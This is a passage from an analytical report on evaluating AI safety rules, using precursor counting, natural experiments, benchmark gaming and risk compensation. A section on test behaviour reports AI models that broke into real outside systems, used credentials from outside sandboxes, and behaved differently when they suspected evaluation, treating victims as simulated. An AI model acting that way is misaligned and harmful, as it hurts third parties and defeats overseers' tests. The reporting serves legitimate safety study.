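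Before commissioning a study, a regulator should write down what it would do after each possible result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak under several hypothetical results of a future trial. If the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The actual trial, in which AI made no significant difference, lowered the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. A government that planned to require screening of DNA orders at any risk above 0.5% would have had a reason to run the trial, since one possible result would have changed its policy. If it intended to require screening anyway, the trial would not have affected that decision, though it might have helped with others.

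A regulator can sometimes learn more by adopting a rule than by studying it. If the logging rule is easy to repeal, the regulator could adopt it for a year and watch whether research moves to careless developers. People would have some protection in the meantime. Waiting for better evidence makes more sense when a rule would be hard to undo, or when even a short trial could do serious harm.

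## Checking the effect after adoption

A regulator who adopts a rule partly to learn from it has to decide what to watch. Because catastrophes are rare, the regulator can learn almost nothing about the rule from whether one happens.

### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a rule might halve it. If the rule does nothing, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the rule works, the chance is 0.995^10, or about 95%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which measures how strongly ten years without a catastrophe favour the view that the rule works. Someone who was 50% confident that the rule works should now be about 51% confident. To become 95% confident, they would need a ratio of about 20, which would take almost 600 years without a catastrophe.

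Statisticians use the rule of three to find how large a risk a quiet record still allows. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. To derive this, we look for the probability p that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no events:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. If 600 patients take a drug and none has a dangerous reaction, doctors can be fairly confident that fewer than one patient in 200 would. We would need 600 years without a catastrophe to show in the same way that an annual risk is below one in 200. The approximation is poor for small n, but the exact equation shows that ten years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above about 26%.

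The rule of three also assumes that all the trials are alike. AI systems have changed so much since 2022 that years without a catastrophe from the early systems are weak evidence about later ones.

### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

Some philosophers think that our survival is even weaker evidence about extinction risk than these figures suggest. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate the frequency of events that would leave no observers, because everyone who examines the record belongs to a species that survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar point in 2005. Even if the average region of space were sterilised every thousand years, anyone alive would be in a region that had escaped.

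In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 possible histories of a single period, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that life survives, and 45 end in extinction. Survivors therefore see an eruption in 5 of 55 histories, or about 9%, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. This seems to show that survivors should revise their estimates upwards.

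*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival. If the chance of an eruption were 50%, life would have a 55% chance of getting through each period and practically no chance of getting through 100 of them. A long history is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rarer than that. According to Thomas, this cancels out the upward correction, so the observed frequency is about right.

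Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose own existence doesn't depend on it. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so nobody would accuse her of bias when she concludes from its long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions as she does. They also know that they are the ones on Earth, but Thomas sees no reason why that should change their estimate. He accepts that the argument depends on the disputed question of whether people should reason as if they had once not known who they were and then found out.

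Thomas's argument seems right for asteroids and volcanoes, where the record is very long. For AI the dispute makes little difference, because the record is so short that survival would be weak evidence even if it counted in full. Whoever is right, nobody will be left to report the failure if a rule against extinction fails, so every evaluation of the rule will come from a world where people survived. We therefore need evidence from events that people can observe whether or not the rule works.

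### Counting precursors

A precursor is a smaller or earlier event, such as a near miss, that tends to come before a catastrophe and happens often enough to count. Suppose regulators expect 40 precursors a year without a rule and 20 if the rule works, and they count exactly 20 in the year after adopting it. That count is about 460 times as likely if the rule works as it would be if the rule did nothing. If fewer precursors mean less risk, regulators would therefore learn far more from one year of counting precursors than from centuries of waiting for a catastrophe.

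American nuclear regulators have worked this way since 1979, when they set up a precursor programme shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the method. Power stations must report every failure of a safety function. Analysts select the events that could have contributed to severe damage to a reactor's core. They then work out what might have happened next and use past failure rates to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For example, suppose a station loses its outside power. If its backup generators have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and its operators then have a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time, the event had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to severe damage.

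For 1969 to 1979, the analysts found 169 precursors and estimated a rate of 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. Regulators required many changes after Three Mile Island. For 1980 and 1981, the analysts found 58 precursors but estimated a rate of only 0.16, about a fourteenth of the earlier one. The number of precursors per year hadn't fallen, so simply counting them would not have shown the improvement. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures.

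This is fairly good evidence that the changes worked, because the analysts used the same process for both periods. However, two years is short, and operators frightened by the accident might have made some of the changes anyway. Later comparisons are less reliable. The programme revised its selection criteria and risk models so often that Sattison warns against using its reports to work out an overall trend.

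A few events can also account for most of the risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that current oversight is effective. The trend is consistent with that, but we can't tell from the trend alone what would have happened under weaker oversight.

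The method depends on honest reporting. Nuclear inspectors work permanently at each site and penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance with the reporting law "virtually absolute". Without such checks, a rule that discouraged people from reporting near misses would appear to prevent them. California's first reports on AI incidents, by contrast, may show a rise simply because the reporting duty is new and companies are still learning what to report.

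AI regulators also lack the failure rates that make the nuclear calculation possible. Engineers know roughly how often a diesel generator fails to start because they have started them many thousands of times. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model that escaped its developer's control would find somewhere to run, get money or avoid being shut down. Four incidents would together carry a 0.04% risk of catastrophe if each had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to one, but almost 4% if each had a one in 100 chance. Regulators can still tell whether similar incidents are becoming more or less common, but they can't yet convert the number of incidents into a chance of catastrophe.

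### When people comply and outcomes don't change

Compliance is easier to observe than precursors, but it can mislead. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

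Many health systems then adopted the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, comparing three months before each hospital adopted it with three months afterwards, across more than 215,000 operations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

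In the Ontario study, the confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist could have reduced deaths modestly, though not by half. The first eight hospitals may have used the checklist more thoroughly, since researchers supported them and observed whether staff carried out six important safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. In Ontario, hospitals reported their own compliance to the government, and a nurse could tick every box without anyone in the room paying more attention. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with. And because the first study had no comparison hospitals, some of its improvement may have come from other changes made at the same time.

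A regulator who required safety reviews of AI models could easily get a result like Ontario's. Every company might report that it had reviewed every model, while the reviewers found nothing that staff would otherwise have missed. The regulator would learn more by counting how many serious faults the reviewers found, how many of those the company fixed, and how many planted faults the reviewers caught. These figures are more closely related to the outcome and harder to produce just by filling in a form.

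### Natural experiments

An unexpected event sometimes changes policy more in some places than in others, and researchers can then compare those places almost as they would in an experiment. The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 led Japan to halt all its reactors and Germany to close several of its own immediately. Both governments acted as a precaution, and researchers have since estimated some of the costs.

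In Japan, electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and by much less elsewhere. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared the regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the country's population. An earlier estimate attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima.

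Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly records from German power stations to train a model that predicted how much each one would have generated if the country's reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. The large difference is a reason not to rely on the exact amount, but both estimates are in the billions.

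These studies measured the harm the closures caused, but nobody can observe the accidents they may have prevented. We can calculate how bad those accidents would have to be to outweigh that harm. If ten reactors had the American rate of severe core damage estimated for 1980 and 1981, one of them would suffer such damage about every 625 years. The average accident would then have to kill almost 690,000 people to match the 1,100 deaths a year from pollution, far more than mainstream estimates for Chernobyl. The American rate is old and may not apply to German reactors, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion. People can make a similar calculation for any rule meant to reduce a risk they can't observe, once they have measured the harm the rule causes.

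Natural experiments with AI rules are harder to find. The leading companies sell the same models in many states and countries, so a company that changes its practices to satisfy California will probably change them everywhere. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold, but there are too few of either for a reliable result. Rules that apply to one kind of product, or that start on different dates for different companies, would be easier to study.

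### Modelling the world without the rule

If the whole world adopts a rule, there is no group without the rule to compare against. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists have estimated its effect by simulating a "world avoided" in which CFC production continued.

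Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that without the Montreal Protocol, production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. This result makes the treaty one of the best candidates for a rule that prevented a global disaster.

The later figure depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Over 50 years, production grows 4.4-fold at 3% a year but only 1.6-fold at 1%. People would probably also have cut back on CFCs at some point without the treaty, since the United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978 and the damage would have become obvious. Estimates over a shorter period are more reliable because the assumptions have much less time to go wrong. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger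 by 2013.

These simulations are credible because scientists can check the chemistry. They enter the actual emissions, compare the simulated ozone layer with measurements, and then change the emissions to those of a world without the treaty. Researchers can't yet run an equivalent test on simulations of how fast AI would improve under different rules, because nobody has observed AI rapidly improving itself. They can still check the intermediate steps. If a simulation predicts that a rule will slow a company's experiments by 10% over six months, the company can measure the actual slowdown.

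### Successful preparation or false alarm?

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might have treated the new year as 1900. Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion or more to prevent this problem, known as Y2K. Very little went wrong, but we would expect that whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

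The economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, the unprepared should have suffered more. This is a good reason to think some of the spending was wasteful, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Those who did little often depended less on old, custom software. They could also use products that suppliers had already repaired for other customers, and wait to fix things until they broke.

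Some systems did fail. The United States lost information from several spy satellites for days after a ground station malfunctioned, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These cases show that the fault was real and could cause harm, but not that thousands of such failures would have combined into a catastrophe.

The most direct evidence came from programmers who set the clocks forward on copies of their systems before repairing them. If organisations had recorded and published all the failures they saw in these tests, we would know much more about what the repairs prevented. AI developers can similarly test a model in a secure environment with and without a safeguard. If attackers succeed in 30 of 100 attempts without the safeguard and 2 of 100 with it, the developer has direct evidence of what the safeguard does,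 even if no real attacker ever appears. The test can't measure how many real attackers there would have been.

### Have AI companies kept their commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 AI companies had kept eight commitments they had made from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting the weights of their models.

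A company may score low despite keeping its promise, for example if it protected its weights without publishing the details. We also can't tell from a high score whether the promise changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but in many cases only because they didn't make models that produce them. The first companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies report how their actions differed from what they would have done anyway.

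Some companies also did not keep a later set of promises. Twenty companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the other twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether the companies have kept their commitments.

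Companies also change the wording of their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked 710 commitments or changes through 12 revisions of frameworks from seven developers. When a developer made a meaningful change to an existing commitment, it weakened, removed or moved the commitment about 75% of the time. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it much harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

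Where developers published an account of what they had changed, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the important changes from it. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard, which required only a mention of the general type of commitment. An auditor who checks a company only against its current framework could therefore conclude that it had kept every promise, without noticing that some had become easier to keep.

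The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we count those as improvements, a little under half of all the changes made the frameworks weaker. Zhu also relied on language models and his own judgement to classify the changes, with no independent human coder. Still, the study includes a rough test of California's duty to justify such changes, which took effect in January 2026. In three revisions before that date, 60% of the important changes were hard to identify, compared with 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, but they show no sign that the law made changes easier to identify.

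There is limited public evidence that outside testing leads companies to act. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 179 cases between March 2023 and August 2026 in which outside evaluators found significant risk. In 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly described a specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Some companies probably fixed problems without announcing it, so the true share of ignored findings could be much lower, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much lower.

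There is also evidence that rules have changed what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make dangerous weapons. This is how an if-then commitment is meant to work. The developers added the safeguards even though they also block some harmless requests. But they might have added similar protections without a written commitment, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

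Researchers have a chance to collect better evidence from a new set of promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If researchers document now what audits and controls each company already has, they can later tell which ones are new.

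### Test behaviour as a precursor

Unsafe behaviour in tests is one of the few possible precursors of an AI catastrophe that people can already count. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

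Anthropic had already been searching its own records for similar events. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The company later found a fourth case among transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

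Nine cases in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, while four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. The rates differ so much mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A fall in incidents per transcript could therefore mean that models had become safer, or just that more of the transcripts involved harmless work. To compare one year with another, a company needs to count how often a model had the opportunity to cause the harm. It also needs to search equally hard each time, since Anthropic would have reported three incidents instead of four if it had stopped after the first search.

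Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 cites these recent incidents as the reason for raising the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic doesn't put numbers on these categories, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a sandbox, or isolated computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the next version, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

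A twelvefold fall is less encouraging if the models behave differently outside tests, and newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined the models' internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a separate British test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

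We can estimate whether suspicion alone could explain the improvement. Suppose Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.2 is just as unsafe except that it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one. If Mythos 5.2 suspects a test 43% of the time, the rate of unsafe behaviour would fall from 39% to 22%, so most of the improvement would have to be real. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the rate would fall to 1.6%, and suspicion could explain the whole improvement. The 43% figure is probably more relevant, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But neither figure comes from the sandbox test, so we can't tell from them whether suspicion explains the improvement.

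Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. If a model is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real, tests could overstate how dangerous it is in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence. That is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are simulated can do just as much damage.

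The effect of suspicion could therefore go in either direction, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of its direction or size. Developers could measure it by running the same scenario in more and less realistic versions, or by weakening the internal activity associated with suspicion and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They could also compare test results with its behaviour in ordinary work. Until they do, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is moderate evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence that any particular rule worked, because Anthropic changed many things between the two models.

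### What to record before a rule takes effect

Most of these difficulties are easier to deal with before a rule takes effect. The table shows what a regulator could record before introducing the rule from the earlier example, which requires developers to log their AI agents' jobs.

| What to record | How it helps later |
|---|---|
| A dated copy of the rule and of each company's own policy | Auditors can tell if the wording has become weaker |
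| Which companies already keep such logs, and which plan to | The regulator doesn't credit the rule with what companies would have done anyway |
| Unapproved jobs in the past year, and how many jobs agents started in total | The regulator can compare rates instead of raw counts |
| How staff searched for unapproved jobs | A more thorough search doesn't look like an increase in danger |
| How many secretly planted jobs each company catches | The regulator can measure detection as well as compliance |
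| Where research is taking place, including at companies the rule doesn't cover | The regulator can see if risky work has moved |
| Forecasts of all these figures with and without the rule | People can't adjust their expectations to fit the results |

Companies should also keep old models and a set of test scenarios that they never use in training. If a company changes its tests and its model at the same time, it can run the new tests on the old model to see how much of the difference in results comes from the tests. The nuclear programme lost the ability to follow long-term trends partly because its methods kept changing.

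The records need to cover a period long enough to distinguish an effect from chance. Suppose companies find 12 unapproved jobs in the quarter before the rule and 6 in the quarter after it. If the rule had no effect and the 18 jobs were divided at random between the two quarters, the chance of a fall at least this large would be about 12%. If they find 48 in the year before and 24 in the year after, the chance is less than 1%. A regulator who starts counting only when the rule takes effect will have no earlier figures for comparison.

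If possible, the regulator should choose by lot which companies start following the rule first. If one group starts six months before the other, an industry-wide change during that time, such as a more capable generation of models, would affect both groups, but only one would be following the rule. There are few frontier developers, so it may be better to randomise among teams or computing clusters within each company. The later group would go without protection for six months, which is hard to justify if the danger is immediate but much easier if the regulator needs that time to train auditors anyway.

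Before seeing any results, the regulator should also write down which ones would lead it to repeal, keep or strengthen the rule. For example, it could decide to replace the logging rule if companies catch fewer than 70% of planted jobs after a year, or if more than a tenth of the restricted research has moved to companies outside the rule. Otherwise the rule's supporters can take a fall in incidents as proof that it works, but still defend it after a rise by saying it needs more time.

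## How rules fail and how each failure shows

A regulator who sees that a rule is failing also needs to know why, because different failures need different repairs. If companies have learned to pass a test without becoming safer, the regulator needs a better test, but that won't help if research has moved to careless developers.

### Gaming the proxy

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a safety test might give a model 3 points for each month engineers spend making it more capable and 1 point for each month they spend making it safer. A company that wants the highest score will spend every month on capability, and the score will rise even if the model becomes more dangerous.

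*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety tests of the time had this weakness. Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely these scores matched the models' ranking on each safety test. The correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. By comparison, the capability tests' average correlation with one another was only 67.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

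On other tests, more capable models did worse. For example, they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −67% between capability and avoiding this fault. The choice of formula also mattered. Two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had very different correlations with plain accuracy, 20% for one and 96% for the other.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias test, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Companies often report that score as their only bias result for a new model, although Ren and colleagues had criticised a similar use of BBQ two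 years earlier.

A model can even get a respectable score without exercising any judgement. R-Judge is a test in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

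F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

Labelling every record in the R-Judge test unsafe earns an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Another test, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look harmless. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

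Many tests are also unrealistic or poorly analysed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of the safety tests it reviewed use a single exchange with the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 articles about AI tests, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

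These studies show that companies could game safety tests, but not that they do. More direct evidence of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions there before it released Llama 4. A company that can publish the best of many results may rank higher without having a better model. Developers can similarly get around compute thresholds by stopping training just below the limit, and the thresholds also go out of date.

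An imperfect test can still be useful. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were better at ordinary tasks but not consistently safer. AgentHarm scores also correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models resist attempts to get around their restrictions, even after adjusting for general knowledge. The two tests measure similar behaviour, so the correlation is good evidence about harmful compliance but not about safety in general.

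A regulator should suspect gaming if a score improves while other measures of the same danger don't. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report how strongly its scores correlate with capability. Test designers can also publish the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, and auditors can keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

### Risk compensation

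Even if a safeguard works, people may respond to it by taking more risk. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) studied the seat belts and other devices that American law required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them, but Peltzman found that drivers' behaviour had cancelled out almost all of this gain. There were signs that more people inside cars survived, while more pedestrians died.

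Later research has mostly found a much smaller effect. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that when American states introduced seat-belt laws, deaths among people in cars fell and deaths among people outside them did not rise significantly. But Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers without them and had about as many accidents.

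*Risky Business* (Hedlund, 2000) suggests that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure by taking more risk if they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain and they are free to change their behaviour. AI developers know what safeguards they have, can profit from an earlier release and mostly set their own schedules. They may therefore compensate more than drivers do, though there is little direct evidence of this.

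In some models of technology races, safer technology makes a disaster more likely. Consider two developers competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no chance of disaster. If one rushes, it will beat a careful rival, but it has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose each developer values both disaster and defeat at 0. Rushing is worth 40 and being careful is worth 50, so neither will rush if it expects the other to be careful. If safety research halves the chance that rushing causes a disaster to 30%, rushing becomes worth 70. Both developers now rush, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%.

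The result depends on how bad the developers think a disaster would be. If they value it at −100, rushing is worth only 40 even after the improvement, and both can remain careful. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take more risk when they dislike a rival winning almost as much as a disaster.

#### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

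Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could be harmful even without a race. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually cause a serious failure, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
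3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

To test the argument, suppose a failure would do 1 unit of damage now or 10 units later. If a failure happens now, people will stop building AI and avoid the later one. If it doesn't, the later failure is certain. Without safety work, the chance of a failure now is 50%, so the expected damage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. If safety work reduces that chance to 10%, the expected damage rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1.

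But if the same work also halves the chance of the later failure, the expected damage falls to 4.6. If people would carry on after an early failure, and the later failure is certain with or without safety work, that work lowers the expected damage from 10.5 to 10.1.

Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think that failure can't be avoided forever. Fallible people have to build and run every safeguard, and near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage does. The annual risk is therefore unlikely ever to reach zero, but failure may still be avoidable if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year, the chance of failure over all time is only about 19%. If it stays at 10%, failure is 99% likely within 44 years. Nobody knows how quickly people can reduce the risk, so it's uncertain whether failure can be avoided forever.

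The argument also gives little reason to allow small disasters so that people can learn from them, because developers can learn from near misses and planted faults. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both prevent a failure and make it less severe, like handles on the rock that the climber can grab as she falls. They also suggest that AI that seems safe may attract more funding, which could make dangerous AI arrive sooner. This suggestion is the most plausible part of their case, and it doesn't depend on failure being certain.

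To detect risk compensation, a regulator can record what else developers change when they add a safeguard. They may shorten their tests, release sooner or give AI agents more access. A rule can limit this by restricting the risky activity as well as requiring the safeguard. For example, it could require developers to monitor their agents and forbid them to expand the agents' access for six months.

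### Displacement

A rule that binds only careful developers may move dangerous work to careless ones. Suppose careful developers create 1 unit of risk per unit of research, careless developers create 3, and the rule stops 10 units of research at careful developers. Total risk falls by 4 if 2 of those units move to careless developers, but rises by 5 if 5 units move. In this example, the rule reduces risk only if less than a third of the research moves.

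In 2001, the American government limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American output in the field fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. It recovered after 2003, partly because American scientists got around the restriction by working with partners abroad. Frontier AI research may be harder to move abroad because it depends on large data centres.

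Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause on AI could do harm. Research might move to secret programmes or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift research to the armed forces, with less public oversight. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Governments might also create a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause.

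Progress in chips and algorithms could continue during a pause. If the two together made computing three times as effective each year, developers could start again after three years with 27 times as much effective computing power. They would have had no chance to learn from intermediate models.

Bostrom thinks these dangers depend on who imposes the pause. A leading company can pause without any new authority, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can continue for longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or last too long. A worldwide ban could prevent research from moving elsewhere, but it might become permanent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he adds that even a failed campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety.

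Displacement may also be smaller than it first appears, because rivals often copy the leading developers and would have fewer new methods to copy if the leaders slowed down.

The clearest sign of displacement is that developers the rule doesn't cover gain a larger share of chips, researchers and large training runs after it takes effect. Legislators can respond by covering the activity wherever it happens, including at contractors and start-ups. For research in different countries, Bostrom suggests that America and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

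### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer is careful and well-meaning, one developer's misjudgment may be enough for a dangerous step to be taken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The journal *PLOS ONE* published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2018, after at least two other journals had rejected the paper. Critics feared that it would help someone recreate smallpox, and people still disagree about whether publication was a mistake. The earlier rejections didn't prevent publication because only one journal had to accept the paper.

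Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position defer to the group, for example by acting only if a majority agrees. Deferring makes mistakes much rarer, but it can stop someone who is right from acting. The table shows results for hypothetical developers who each have a 5% chance of approving a dangerous step and a 30% chance of approving a safe one.

| Developers who must agree (of 10) | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Chance that a safe step goes ahead |
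|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

Under majority rule, the group would almost never take the safe step. Requiring just one other developer to agree removes most of the danger and keeps most of the benefit.

The curse is weaker if developers share the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, all ten would be wrong together 5% of the time, and asking a second developer would not help. But the safety researchers Baig and colleagues tested barely agreed before discussion, so judgements about AI safety may be fairly independent.

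A developer should doubt its own judgement if others could have taken the same step and decided against it, or if it thinks the danger is far lower than they do. Before doing something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, it could ask a reviewer from another organisation to judge the evidence without knowing the developer's conclusion. Such a review shouldn't be required for warnings, because an employee who is the only one to notice a danger needs to be able to report it.

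### Abandonment under pressure

A company may follow a rule only until it becomes expensive. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

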